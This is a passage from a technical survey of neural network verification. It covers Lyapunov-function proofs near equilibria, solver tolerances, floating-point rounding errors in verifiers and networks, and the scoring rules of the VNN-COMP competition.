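Each halving divides both numbers by about four, so the verifier never gets closer to deciding the box next to zero. Tighter bounds can't change this, just as they can't resolve an ordinary tie.

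A solver with a tolerance stops, but its answer is of little use here. If the user asks dReal for a state with h ≤ 0 and sets δ to 0.001, dReal can answer "δ-sat" on the basis of any state within about 0.03 of the origin. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, warn that dReal may return such counterexamples close to the origin. Stable systems can also produce this answer, so it doesn't distinguish them from unstable ones.

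The opposite kind of tolerance, which accepts small violations, can let an unstable system pass. Consider a system that changes at the rate 0.0001x − x³. Nonzero states within 0.01 of zero move away from it, and the system settles at 0.01 or −0.01. Yet with V = x²/2, V̇ never rises above 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, so a verifier that tolerates violations of 10⁻⁸ would approve V.

In an introductory example for discrete time, Li and colleagues use a tolerance of this kind "to handle the equilibrium". Their α,β-CROWN script requires V(next state) − V(x) + 0.1 V(x) to be below 10⁻⁶, so V at the next state is below 0.9 V(x) + 10⁻⁶. This guarantees that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, but no further, provided that the trajectory stays in the verified box. The tolerance has the same effect as leaving a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium unproved.

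### Cutting out a ball

Many methods explicitly exclude such a neighbourhood and verify V̇ < 0 only at distances of at least ρ from the origin. In the one-neuron example with ρ = 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth), repeated halving proves the condition with only 40 pieces on each side of zero, two for every doubling of the distance.

The count stays low because the bound's error shrinks along with h as x approaches zero. If the error were Kw on every box of width w, the boxes near ρ could be only about ρ²/K wide, and their number would grow like 1/ρ. The solver's tolerance also limits how small the ball can be. In the example, h is about ρ² at the edge of the ball, so dReal needs a δ below 10⁻⁴ for a radius of 0.01 and below 10⁻¹² for a radius of 10⁻⁶.

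The proof then shows that every trajectory starting in a suitable level set reaches the ball, but not that it stays there or goes on to the origin. The unstable system above passes the test with ρ = 0.02, even though its trajectories end up at ±0.01.

V also limits how far a trajectory can stray after reaching the ball. Let c₁ be the maximum of V on the ball. When a trajectory leaves the ball, V is at most c₁, and V decreases while the trajectory is outside. The trajectory therefore stays in the set where V ≤ c₁, provided that this set also lies inside the verified region.

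That level set can be much larger than the ball. With V = x² + 100y² and a ball of radius 0.01, c₁ is 0.01, and the level set extends to x = ±0.1, ten times the radius. A paper that reports only the radius of its excluded ball can make the guarantee look tighter than it is.

### Cutting out a level set

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, remove a level set of V from the start. They choose two levels, c₁ < c₂, and verify two conditions on a box:

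1. V̇ < 0 wherever V lies between c₁ and c₂.
2. Wherever the set V ≤ c₂ touches a side of the box, the trajectories point inwards.

Together these conditions guarantee that no trajectory leaves either level set, and that every trajectory starting in the larger one enters the smaller one in finite time. They don't guarantee asymptotic stability, because inside the smaller set the system could circle forever or settle at a different point. In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues argue that the smaller set is tiny in practice, so the larger one is essentially part of the region of attraction. The weaker guarantee is good enough for a machine whose sensors can't resolve the smaller set.

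The two-stage method has to exclude a region around the equilibrium because its V is the output of a sigmoid, and training doesn't make that output exactly zero or lowest at the equilibrium. Suppose training the one-neuron example produces V(x) = (x − 0.01)²/2 instead of x²/2. Then V̇ = (x − 0.01) f(x), which is positive for x between 0 and 0.01. These violations are real, so tighter bounds would not remove them. With c₁ just above 0.00005, the method excludes the interval from 0 to 0.02 and can prove that every trajectory from the larger set ends up in that interval.

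Earlier work found the levels c₁ and c₂ by bisection, with a new verification run for each trial value. In the two-stage method, α,β-CROWN adjusts them during a single run. When it finds a violation in one of the boxes with the worst bounds, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ to exclude the violating state. These changes only shrink the band between the levels, so boxes already verified remain verified.

Li and colleagues timed dReal and α,β-CROWN on these systems:

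| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 142 s | 3.7 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s |
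| Planar quadrotor (weaker property) | 6 | – | 209,504 s |

With two state variables, α,β-CROWN was between 30 and 10,000 times faster. With four, it took 21 hours, and with six, it took 58 hours to prove much less. For the quadrotor, the levels were 0.2 and 0.20001, so the verifier checked V̇ only in the thin band between them. This proves that trajectories can't leave the set V ≤ 0.2, but not that they approach the equilibrium.

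Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the products in ∇V·f, which linear functions bound poorly. Their evidence for convergence in the six-dimensional systems is that gradient searches found no violation. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, those searches did find violations, and the evidence is instead more than a million simulated trajectories, all of which converged.

### Dividing out the zero

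Dividing h by x² fixes the problem in the one-neuron example. The quotient, 2 tanh(x)/x − 1, has the same sign as h for x ≠ 0. It tends to 1 at the origin and falls to 0.523 at x = ±1, so the rescaled condition has a margin of 0.52 on the interval from −1 to 1. Splitting can then prove the condition if the verifier has a bound for tanh(x)/x that remains accurate at zero.

With several state variables, Liu and colleagues achieve the same effect by linearization. They write f(x) = Ax + g(x), where the matrix A holds the first derivatives of f at the equilibrium, and g is the remainder. If the linear part is stable, a standard matrix equation gives a quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx whose rate of change under the linear part alone is −‖x‖². The remainder adds 2xᵀPg(x), so V falls if, for some number q slightly below 1,

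2xᵀPg(x) ≤ q‖x‖².

Both sides are zero at the origin, which is where dReal gets stuck. But g(0) = 0, so by the mean value theorem, the length of Pg(x) is at most ‖x‖ times the largest value of ‖P·Dg‖ between 0 and x, where Dg is the matrix of first derivatives of g. A factor of ‖x‖² then cancels, and it is enough to verify

2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ q

on a level set of V. At the origin Dg is zero, so this condition reads 0 ≤ q and has a margin of almost 1. By continuity, it also holds on some level set around the origin.

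In the one-neuron example, P is 1/2 and Dg is 2 tanh²(x). With q = 0.99 the condition becomes 2 tanh²(x) ≤ 0.99, which is true for x up to 0.87. From there to 1, h is at least 0.46, so ordinary splitting easily verifies that interval.

Sometimes the local argument is enough for the whole system. Liu and colleagues apply it to a pendulum with a linear controller, whose only nonlinear term is the sine of the angle. The left-hand side is 0.488 × (1 − cos x₁), which never exceeds 0.976, so V decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium. dReal confirmed the condition, with q = 0.9999, in under a millisecond.

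### Handing over from the network to the quadratic

A quadratic Lyapunov function usually proves convergence to the equilibrium only in a small region, the core, so Liu and colleagues add a neural Lyapunov function W to cover a larger region around it. dReal must then verify that W decreases along trajectories at some minimum rate between the levels c₁ and c₂, and that the set W ≤ c₁ lies inside the core. If the set W ≤ c₂ also does not touch the boundary of the domain, every trajectory that starts in it enters the core and converges to the equilibrium. The boxes in the two-stage method play a similar role in the outer band, but here the analytic proof for the core establishes full asymptotic stability.

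The margin also tends to zero at the boundary of the region of attraction. Liu and colleagues train W to approximate a function described by Vladimir Zubov, which equals 0 at the equilibrium, approaches 1 at the boundary, and changes at the rate −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)). Ψ is positive except at the equilibrium, where it is zero, so the rate tends to zero both there and at the boundary, where W approaches 1.

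The user can avoid the outer problem by claiming a slightly smaller region. For a Van der Pol oscillator, Liu and colleagues verified the level c₂ = 0.898, which gave a region covering 95.6% of the volume, compared with 94.2% for a polynomial Lyapunov function. For a stiffer version of the oscillator, they had to stop at 0.64, which gave 85.1%, compared with 70.9% for the polynomial. They can't exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, because they want to prove convergence to that point.

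### Curvature bounds and systems without a useful linear part

Two papers from 2026 use other local arguments. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, March 2026) considers networks that approximate the exact solution of V̇(x) = −ω(x), where ω is a chosen function such as ‖x‖². The residual R = V̇ + ω measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation. If R(x) ≤ ηω(x) for some η below 1, the network is a valid Lyapunov function. If |R(x)| ≤ ηω(x), the network's relative error from the exact solution is also at most η.

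Both sides of this inequality are also zero at the equilibrium. For ω = ‖x‖², Liu instead verifies that, within 0.1 of the origin, the norm of R's matrix of second derivatives is at most 2η. Since R and its gradient are zero at the origin, Taylor's theorem gives |R(x)| ≤ η‖x‖² there. Outside that radius, α,β-CROWN checks the inequality directly. For a pendulum and a network with 400 hidden neurons, this succeeded with η = 0.000033 in about 120 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. With 100 neurons it took 23 seconds, but only for the larger η = 0.0016.

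With a smaller radius, the direct check must cover more of the region where the margin is nearly zero, but a larger radius makes the second derivatives harder to bound.

A fixed tolerance on R, however small, would not give the same result. Liu's counterexample is the system ẋ = −x, with ω = x² and a residual of δ ln 2/|ln|x||. This residual is below δ for |x| < 1/2 and tends to zero at the origin. But a trajectory takes infinitely long to reach the origin, and the residual decreases so slowly that its integral along the trajectory is infinite, so the error in V has no finite limit. A tolerance proportional to ω avoids this because it shrinks along with the quantities in the condition.

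Linearization cannot determine whether the origin is stable for a system such as ẋ = −x³, whose right-hand side has zero derivative there. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, August 2026) covers systems whose leading part is homogeneous of degree d, meaning that doubling x multiplies that part by 2^d. The method divides V̇ by V‖x‖^(d−1). For ẋ = −x³ and V = x²/2, V̇ is −x⁴ and the quotient is −2 at every nonzero x.

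Adding higher-order terms changes the quotient only slightly near the origin. Liu bounds that change by hand in a small ball and uses dReal or α,β-CROWN to verify the surrounding shell. One of the test systems has a cubic leading part with no polynomial Lyapunov function, so a classical polynomial search would fail on it.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, also combine an analytic proof near the origin with dReal elsewhere. They add a quadratic term xᵀPx to the network and use bounds on the first and second derivatives of f to choose a P that guarantees strict decrease near the equilibrium.

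The next table lists verification times from the three papers by Liu and co-workers. The methods and networks differ, so comparing times across papers is not a fair test of the verifiers.

| System | State variables | Source | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Liu and colleagues | 973 s | – |
| Stiffer Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Liu and colleagues | 442 s | – |
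| Two-machine power system | 2 | Liu and colleagues | 3,375 s | – |
| Ten-dimensional test system | 10 | Liu and colleagues | 356 s | – |
| Linked Van der Pol oscillators | 20 | Liu and colleagues | 46,611 s | – |
| Pendulum, 400 neurons | 2 | Liu, March 2026 | – | 120 s |
| Two-machine power system | 2 | Liu, August 2026 | 1,045 s | 20 s |
| System with a cubic leading part | 2 | Liu, August 2026 | 346 s | 53 s |

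The 2023 experiments ran on a laptop, with networks kept small enough for dReal, typically two hidden layers of 30 neurons. The August runs used 48 parallel jobs for dReal and a data-centre graphics processor for α,β-CROWN.

### Equalities that hold by construction

A local proof works only if the equalities at the equilibrium hold exactly. If the trained V has its minimum at 0.01 instead of 0, the decrease condition is false near the origin, and no analysis can prove it. In the March paper, Liu corrects this after training by subtracting V(0) and the linear term ∇V(0)·x from the network. For V(x) = (x − 0.01)²/2, this removes the constant 0.00005 and the term −0.01x, leaving x²/2.

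Other designs make the first Lyapunov condition true for every choice of weights. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use (N(x) − N(0))² + xᵀPx, where N is the network and P is positive definite. This is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, so the verifier only has to prove the decrease condition. In the August paper, Liu multiplies a Lyapunov function already proven valid near the origin by e^(N(x) − N(0)). The exponential is always positive and equals 1 at the origin, so the product, like the original function, strictly decreases close to the equilibrium for any weights.

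Li and colleagues also build their controller so that its output at the equilibrium is exactly the input that holds the system there. They report that two earlier methods for continuous-time systems got this condition wrong. As a result, the origin was not an equilibrium of the controlled system, and the claimed convergence to it was unsound.

### A ReLU certificate still has a hole

Smooth activations keep some curvature in every box, so a piecewise-linear Lyapunov function might seem to avoid the problem. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) train ReLU networks as Lyapunov functions, list every region where a network is linear, and check each one separately. They can check the first condition exactly because a linear function on a polytope has its minimum at a corner.

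The decrease condition still has to hold with equality at the origin. ∇V is constant on each region, but the system's smooth dynamics f satisfy f(0) = 0, so any upper bound on V̇ over a region that touches the origin is at least zero. Yarbrough and colleagues leave out states whose coordinates are all smaller than 10⁻⁶ in absolute value.

A ReLU network does make the tie easier to handle. For the one-neuron controller, take V(x) = |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For positive x, V̇ is x − 2 tanh(x), and the chord below tanh from 0 to 1 gives

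V̇ ≤ −0.523x.

In exact arithmetic, this single line proves that V decreases for all 0 < x ≤ 1, without excluding a region near the origin. On a computer, a rounding error that raises the line slightly makes it positive next to the origin, and Yarbrough and colleagues give numerical precision as their reason for excluding a region there. Near the origin, V now decreases at a rate of about |x| rather than x², so at a distance of 10⁻⁶ the margin is about 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹².

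Yarbrough and colleagues compare their hole with the radii that other tools exclude, which are about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL, 10⁻² for LyZNet and a rescaled 0.1 for the two-stage method. These figures don't measure the same thing. Liu and colleagues used LyZNet, and their quadratic proof covers the excluded core, so nothing remains unproved. The two-stage method excludes a level set that trajectories can't leave. Without a local proof, even a hole of 10⁻⁶ gives convergence only to a small level set around it.

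With the piecewise approach, training and proof together took at most 77 seconds for epidemic models with three to ten state variables, and 3,194 seconds for a robot arm with four. Yarbrough and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on finished ReLU functions, with the same hole. It proved the cases with two or three variables in 10 to 33 seconds, but ran out of time after an hour on the robot arm and on the epidemic models with seven or more variables. Hyperlyve checked the same robot arm function in 143 seconds and the same epidemic functions in about 3 seconds, without a graphics processor.

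However, its three tests don't show that trajectories stay inside the domain. In one test system, x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + x₁x₂ on a square from −10 to 10. At the corner (10, 10) this rate is 90, so a trajectory starting there immediately leaves the square and enters states the verifier hasn't checked. The tests prove convergence only from level sets of V that fit inside the square, apart from the hole. The two-stage method's second condition, on the sides of the box, deals with this problem.

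### When mathematics can replace the tolerance

The local proofs work because the user knows before the search begins where the tie is, how fast both sides of the inequality vanish there, and that the network meets the equality exactly. Dividing out the vanishing factor then turns the tie into an ordinary property with a positive margin. When two class scores tie at some unknown image, the user knows none of this and still needs a tolerance.

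Removing the tie at the equilibrium doesn't reduce the work elsewhere. In August, Liu also trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons for the ten-dimensional test system. Of about a million sampled states, half were inside the proposed region, and the rescaled rate was below −0.01 at all of those. It was also below −0.01 at a further 262,144 samples at distances between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻³ from the origin. Liu describes these results as numerical evidence rather than a proof, because high-dimensional certificates remain difficult for both dReal and α,β-CROWN.

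## Floating-point arithmetic and competition rules: tolerances outside the proof

The convergence theorems and the Lyapunov proofs assume that the network and the verifier calculate with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits in single precision, the usual format for neural networks, and 53 in double precision. The processor normally rounds the result of each addition or multiplication to the nearest such number, which changes it by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its size in single precision and 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. A proof about real numbers therefore applies to the running network only if the margin is larger than the combined effect of these errors.

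### A true property that fails in single precision

Let h(x) = 1 − tanh(x) for x between 0 and 10. Since tanh is increasing, h is lowest at x = 10, where it is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹. So h > 0 on the whole interval, and interval arithmetic with exact numbers proves this without splitting.

Single-precision numbers just below 1, however, are spaced 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Since tanh(10) is much closer to 1 than to the next number down, a program that rounds it correctly gets exactly 1 and computes h(10) = 0. The same happens for every x above about 9.01. Double precision fixes this example, but fails in the same way if x can go up to 20.

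The order of additions also matters. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates this with sums of three numbers. In single precision, working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A neuron may add hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. The same network can therefore give different outputs on different machines.

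### Outward rounding and its cost

The verifier makes rounding errors too. If the exact lower bound on a box is slightly negative, rounding can make it positive, and the verifier then discards a box it should have kept. Outward rounding prevents this by storing an interval in place of each number. After every operation, the program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result.

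PyRAT uses this method, but according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), its sound mode runs only on CPUs, and users can turn it off to save time. PyRAT's developers also promise floating-point soundness only on CPUs, although they entered the tool in the 2026 competition on a machine with a GPU (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

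Fast verifiers on graphics processors usually use standard libraries for matrix products, and these libraries don't support this kind of rounding. GPUPoly, the verifier in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), doesn't use them. It replaces every coefficient in its linear bounds with an interval and widens each sum to allow for other orders of addition. This doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the number of operations.

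These drawbacks probably explain why most such verifiers omit outward rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

Outward rounding also loosens the bounds, which can matter more than the extra time. Murray ran GPUPoly on five image classifiers and measured the share of test images that each network classified correctly and GPUPoly proved robust. In double precision, the share was between 41% and 97%. In single precision, it was still 90% for one handwritten-digit classifier, but at most 0.02% for the other four networks.

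### Networks on which verifiers answer wrongly

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that floating-point errors can produce false proofs. They found counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness claims about an existing network, and designed other networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong answers. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks that exploited numerical errors in a verifier's optimization solver.

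Szász and colleagues showed that a verifier can bound the exact network correctly while its bounds miss the output the network computes in floating point. They prove this can happen even with outward rounding, if the verifier and the network add numbers in different orders. For example, computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right needs no rounding, so a verifier that rounds outward returns exactly 1. A network that adds 1 to 2²⁴ first, in single precision, returns 0, which is outside that bound. If the order is known and never changes, interval arithmetic that follows the same order at the same precision is sound.

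One study tested verifiers on digit classifiers built to behave differently depending on the precision or the order of additions. When this hidden behaviour was triggered, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. The study ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN in single and double precision, and every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four networks tested. One of the networks that every configuration missed never misbehaved in the eight computing environments tried, although some possible order of additions would trigger the behaviour.

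Someone has to design such networks deliberately. Murray also searched for false proofs on three ordinary image classifiers, using a certifier that does its own calculations exactly. In single precision the search found some, but only for radii r between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. It found none at the radii that researchers normally check for these networks, between 0.14 and 0.3. After a weight change made the digit network's rounding errors about a million times larger, 24 of its 9,549 certified images had a nearby image that it classified differently. Its accuracy hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

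The result for ordinary networks may not apply equally to branch-and-bound. Murray's certifier relies on a loose Lipschitz bound, so most properties it proves hold by a wide margin. A branch-and-bound verifier discards a box as soon as its bound is positive, however small.

### The extra error in exp and tanh

ReLU returns either its input or zero, so it adds no rounding error. Murray's theorem requires activations with this property, so it excludes tanh and sigmoid. Murray expects that including them would add only one more term to the error bound.

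To compute tanh, a program calls a mathematical library, and libraries differ. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, note that the floating-point standard, IEEE 754, only recommends correct rounding for such functions. They tested every single-precision input, more than four billion of them, and recorded the largest error in units in the last place. One unit is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, and a correctly rounded result is never off by more than half of it. The last column covers the error function, which GELU needs:

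| Library | exp | tanh | Error function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU C library | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Apple | 0.514 | 0.817 | 0.501 |
| Microsoft | 0.501 | 1.27 | 3.99 |
| Arm Performance Libraries | 0.502 | 2.59 | 1.93 |
| CUDA (Nvidia graphics processors) | 1.94 | 1.82 | 1.04 |
| ROCm (AMD graphics processors) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.51 |

For tanh values between 1/2 and 1, one unit is 6 × 10⁻⁸, so even the largest tanh error in the table is below 2 × 10⁻⁷ there. But a chord or tangent that a verifier computes from a slightly wrong value can cross the true curve, so a sound verifier must shift its lines outwards by at least its library's error. To cover the running network, it must also allow for the error of the library that network uses.

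A reliable limit on this error can be hard to get. Nvidia's programming guide, quoted in Intel's *CUDA vs OpenCL math builtin precision*, warns that its published error figures are "not guaranteed bounds" because the tests behind them were not exhaustive. Gladman and colleagues' figures are true limits for the single-precision versions they tested. Double precision has too many inputs to test them all, so the errors may be larger than any they found. Some libraries also choose different code for different processors.

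A verifier also can't rely on setting the processor's rounding direction. With rounding towards zero, AMD's CPU math library returned exactly 1 for tanh at about 9.01, when it should have returned the floating-point number just below 1. That result would be too high to use as a lower bound.

Rounding can make an increasing function decrease. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). In single precision it equals 0.9375 at x = 15, but about 0.9374999 at x = 15.0000029, because rounding makes the denominator grow faster than the numerator. A verifier that evaluates an increasing function only at the ends of an interval can therefore miss values the program produces. Manino and colleagues checked 57 properties that common activation functions have in exact arithmetic, such as monotonicity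 and symmetry, and 13 failed in single precision.

They also tested eight tools that verify a network's C code directly, including its rounding. On 912 problems, the tools averaged 11% correct answers and 3% incorrect ones, and they couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying the code for functions such as tanh hardly helped.

Correctly rounded functions would give the same result on every machine. Zimmermann (2026), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*, reports that the GNU and LLVM libraries now include more of them. *Correctly Rounded Functions For Vector Applications* (2026) finds that they can run reasonably fast on both CPUs and GPUs, though sometimes much more slowly than less accurate versions. Correct rounding of these functions doesn't remove differences caused by the order of additions.

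### How the competition treats near misses

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition needs rules for which answers to accept despite these errors. In 2026, a tool received 10 points for a correct "verified" or "violated", nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer. Kaulen and colleagues give the same values for 2025. One wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones, so a guess raises a tool's expected score only if its chance of being right is greater than 15 in 16.

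The organizers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that returned "violated" must supply a counterexample, which the organizers check by running the network on it. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, a wrong "verified" can earn full points. One entrant, SobolBox, returns "verified" when the range of outputs it has found by sampling and optimization contains no violation. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound.

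Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the requirements by no more than a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could change the problem, since a property may hold on the permitted region but fail just outside it. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be right under the rules.

The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organizers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running neural networks, on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct, and tools that answered "verified" lose 150 points. If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the input still gets its 10 points, but tools that answered "verified" lose nothing.

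Suppose the property is h > 0 and a tool submits an input where the reference run gives h = 0.00005. That tool gets full points for "violated", and so does a tool that answered "verified", unless another tool finds an exact violation. As with dReal, both answers are acceptable close to the boundary, but this tolerance is meant to allow for differences in how programs run the network.

The reference run also rounds its results, so the rule can penalize a correct proof. In the example h(x) = 1 − tanh(x), a tool could submit x = 10. If the reference run rounds tanh(10) to 1, the organizers would count the resulting h = 0 as an exact violation. Another tool that had proved the property for real numbers would then lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Fixing the software version makes borderline results repeatable, but other software may still give a different result.

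### How large the tolerance must be

Suppose rounding changes the network's value of h by at most E at any permitted input, and the verifier's own rounding can raise its lower bound by at most V. A "verified" answer then applies to the running network if the computed bound is greater than E + V. The user can ask the verifier to prove h > ε, with ε at least E + V, instead of h > 0. With outward rounding, V is zero. If the verifier may approve a property that fails by up to δ, the user must add δ to ε. A counterexample needs no such allowance, because the user can run the actual network on it.

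For the two-neuron tanh network used earlier to show how boxes accumulate, using single precision and CUDA's tanh, the two tanh errors contribute at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ to E and all the other roundings at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, for a total of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The margins in that example were 0.00681 and 0.0000681, about 14,000 and 140 times larger than E, so both proofs still hold if V is equally small. The competition's tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is about 200 times larger than E.

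Rounding can also break the exact equality that the Lyapunov proofs need at the equilibrium. In the one-neuron system x − 2 tanh(x), a small constant error e in the control signal makes the system settle near x = e instead of zero.

Rounding errors grow with the width of a network. When a neuron adds n products in single precision, the rounding error can reach about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. With 784 inputs and a sum of 10, this is about 0.0005. Later layers can amplify this error and add their own.

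Murray turns these limits into a test for robustness. The lead of the correct class at the original image, as the running network computes it, must be greater than

L·r + E₁ + E₂.

Here L limits how fast the exact lead can fall, E₁ is the largest possible rounding error in the lead at the image itself, and E₂ is the largest anywhere within radius r. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for ReLU networks in single precision. In the last column, Murray tightened the error limits by comparing the network with a double-precision run:

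| Task | Exact arithmetic | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

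The CIFAR-10 network and the 62-class EMNIST network have the same architecture, but the average rounding allowance was 1.09 times the average L·r for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times for EMNIST. CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to r, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. So no single ε is right for all networks, even those with the same architecture.

Murray's certifier lost no certificates when it allowed for rounding in double precision, but it certified nothing in half precision, which has only 11 significant binary digits. For a small controller in single precision, a tolerance of 0.001 is probably far above the rounding error, while 10⁻⁶ may be close to it. dReal's setting of 10⁻⁹ can help with a question about real numbers, but a margin that small gives little assurance about a network that runs in single precision.

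## What verified, refuted and undecided say about safety

Even without rounding errors, "safe" can mean different things in different tools. It may mean that h is positive on every permitted input, or only that h never falls more than δ below zero. We can compare the tools' answers by working out what each one proves about the margin m.

### What each answer proves

In this table, ℓ is the lowest of the lower bounds on all the boxes, and u is the lowest value of h found at an actual input:

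| Result of the search | What it proves | Is h > 0 everywhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive lower bound on every box | m ≥ ℓ > 0 | yes |
| "unsat" from dReal for h ≤ 0 | m > 0 | yes |
| An input with h(x) ≤ 0 | m ≤ 0 | no |
| δ-counterexample with h(x) > 0 | m ≤ δ | undecided |
| "δ-sat" from dReal for h ≤ 0 | m ≤ δ | undecided |
| Gap u − ℓ of at most ε, with ℓ ≤ 0 < u | −ε < m ≤ ε | undecided |
| Timeout with ℓ ≤ 0 < u | ℓ ≤ m ≤ u | undecided |

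A δ-counterexample and a closed gap around zero both leave the sign of m unknown, but the δ-counterexample carries more risk. Charon stops at the first input where h is at most δ, so the property may fail badly at an input it never reached. With a closed gap, m is at least −ε, so the property can't fail by more than ε at any input.

### One network, three thresholds

The two-neuron tanh network from the discussion of the cluster problem has the margin c − 1.52319. With a tolerance of 0.001 for both δ and ε, three values of c give these results:

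| c | Margin | Charon's rule (stop if h ≤ δ) | Closing the gap to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.53 | 0.00681 | verified | verified, with ℓ at least 0.0058 |
| 1.52 | −0.00319 | counterexample | refuted, with u at most −0.0021 |
| 1.5232 | 0.0000117 | δ-counterexample | verified or undecided |

At c = 1.53 the margin is larger than the tolerance, so no input can trigger a false alarm. At c = 1.52 Charon's gradient search should end near x = 0, where h is negative. If it stopped early, between 0.071 and 0.081 from zero, it would return an input where h is positive but below 0.001. The user would then have a δ-counterexample to a property that really is false.

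At c = 1.5232 the property is true, but h is below 0.001 for every x within 0.039 of zero. Charon searches for a counterexample before it computes any bounds, so it raises a false alarm immediately. A search that closes the gap may do better, depending on its bounds. With the midpoint tangents used earlier, it proves the property at once, but with interval arithmetic it may stop at ℓ = −0.0005 and leave the property undecided.

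### A tolerance on the unsafe side

Now let c be 1.5228. The margin is −0.00039, and the property fails for every x within about 0.025 of zero. Suppose an optimizer tests x = 0.035, finds h = 0.0004, and computes a lower bound of −0.0005. The two numbers differ by less than the tolerance of 0.001, so it stops, having correctly found the minimum to within that tolerance. But if the user, or a script that calls the optimizer, treats "zero to within 0.001" as satisfying the requirement, a network with real violations passes the check.

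The tolerance in Charon and dReal can only cause false alarms, while the algorithm of Wei and colleagues may approve a property that fails by up to δ. If a program reports only the bounds ℓ and u, its tolerance can cause either error, depending on how the user interprets the bounds.

### E-Globe: stopping when the gap is small

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided tolerance on ReLU networks. An exact answer is possible for these networks, so the tolerance only saves time. The verifier splits neurons and gets its lower bounds from β-CROWN. For upper bounds, it represents each undecided ReLU exactly using two non-negative numbers p and q, where the neuron's input is p − q, its output is p, and p times q must be zero. A local solver then looks for a low value of h under these constraints, and every exact solution corresponds to a real run of the network.

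E-Globe stops when u − ℓ is at most ε. It returns "safe" only if ℓ is positive and "unsafe" only if u is negative. Otherwise it reports the gap, so it doesn't present an undecided case as safe. Because it can stop without a verdict, Li, Kazi and colleagues class it as formally incomplete. The loop also has an iteration limit, and the reported gap can exceed ε if the loop reaches it.

The solver's tolerance and the treatment of ties affect how far a user can rely on these answers. The solver lets p times q be as large as 10⁻⁵ for numerical stability, which can shift the upper bound by just under 10⁻⁵. A reported minimum of −0.000005 is therefore a violation only if the network itself gives a negative value at that input. Papers also differ on ties. Li, Kazi and colleagues define a network as safe if the minimum is zero or more, while Anderson and colleagues count an input with tied scores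 as a counterexample.

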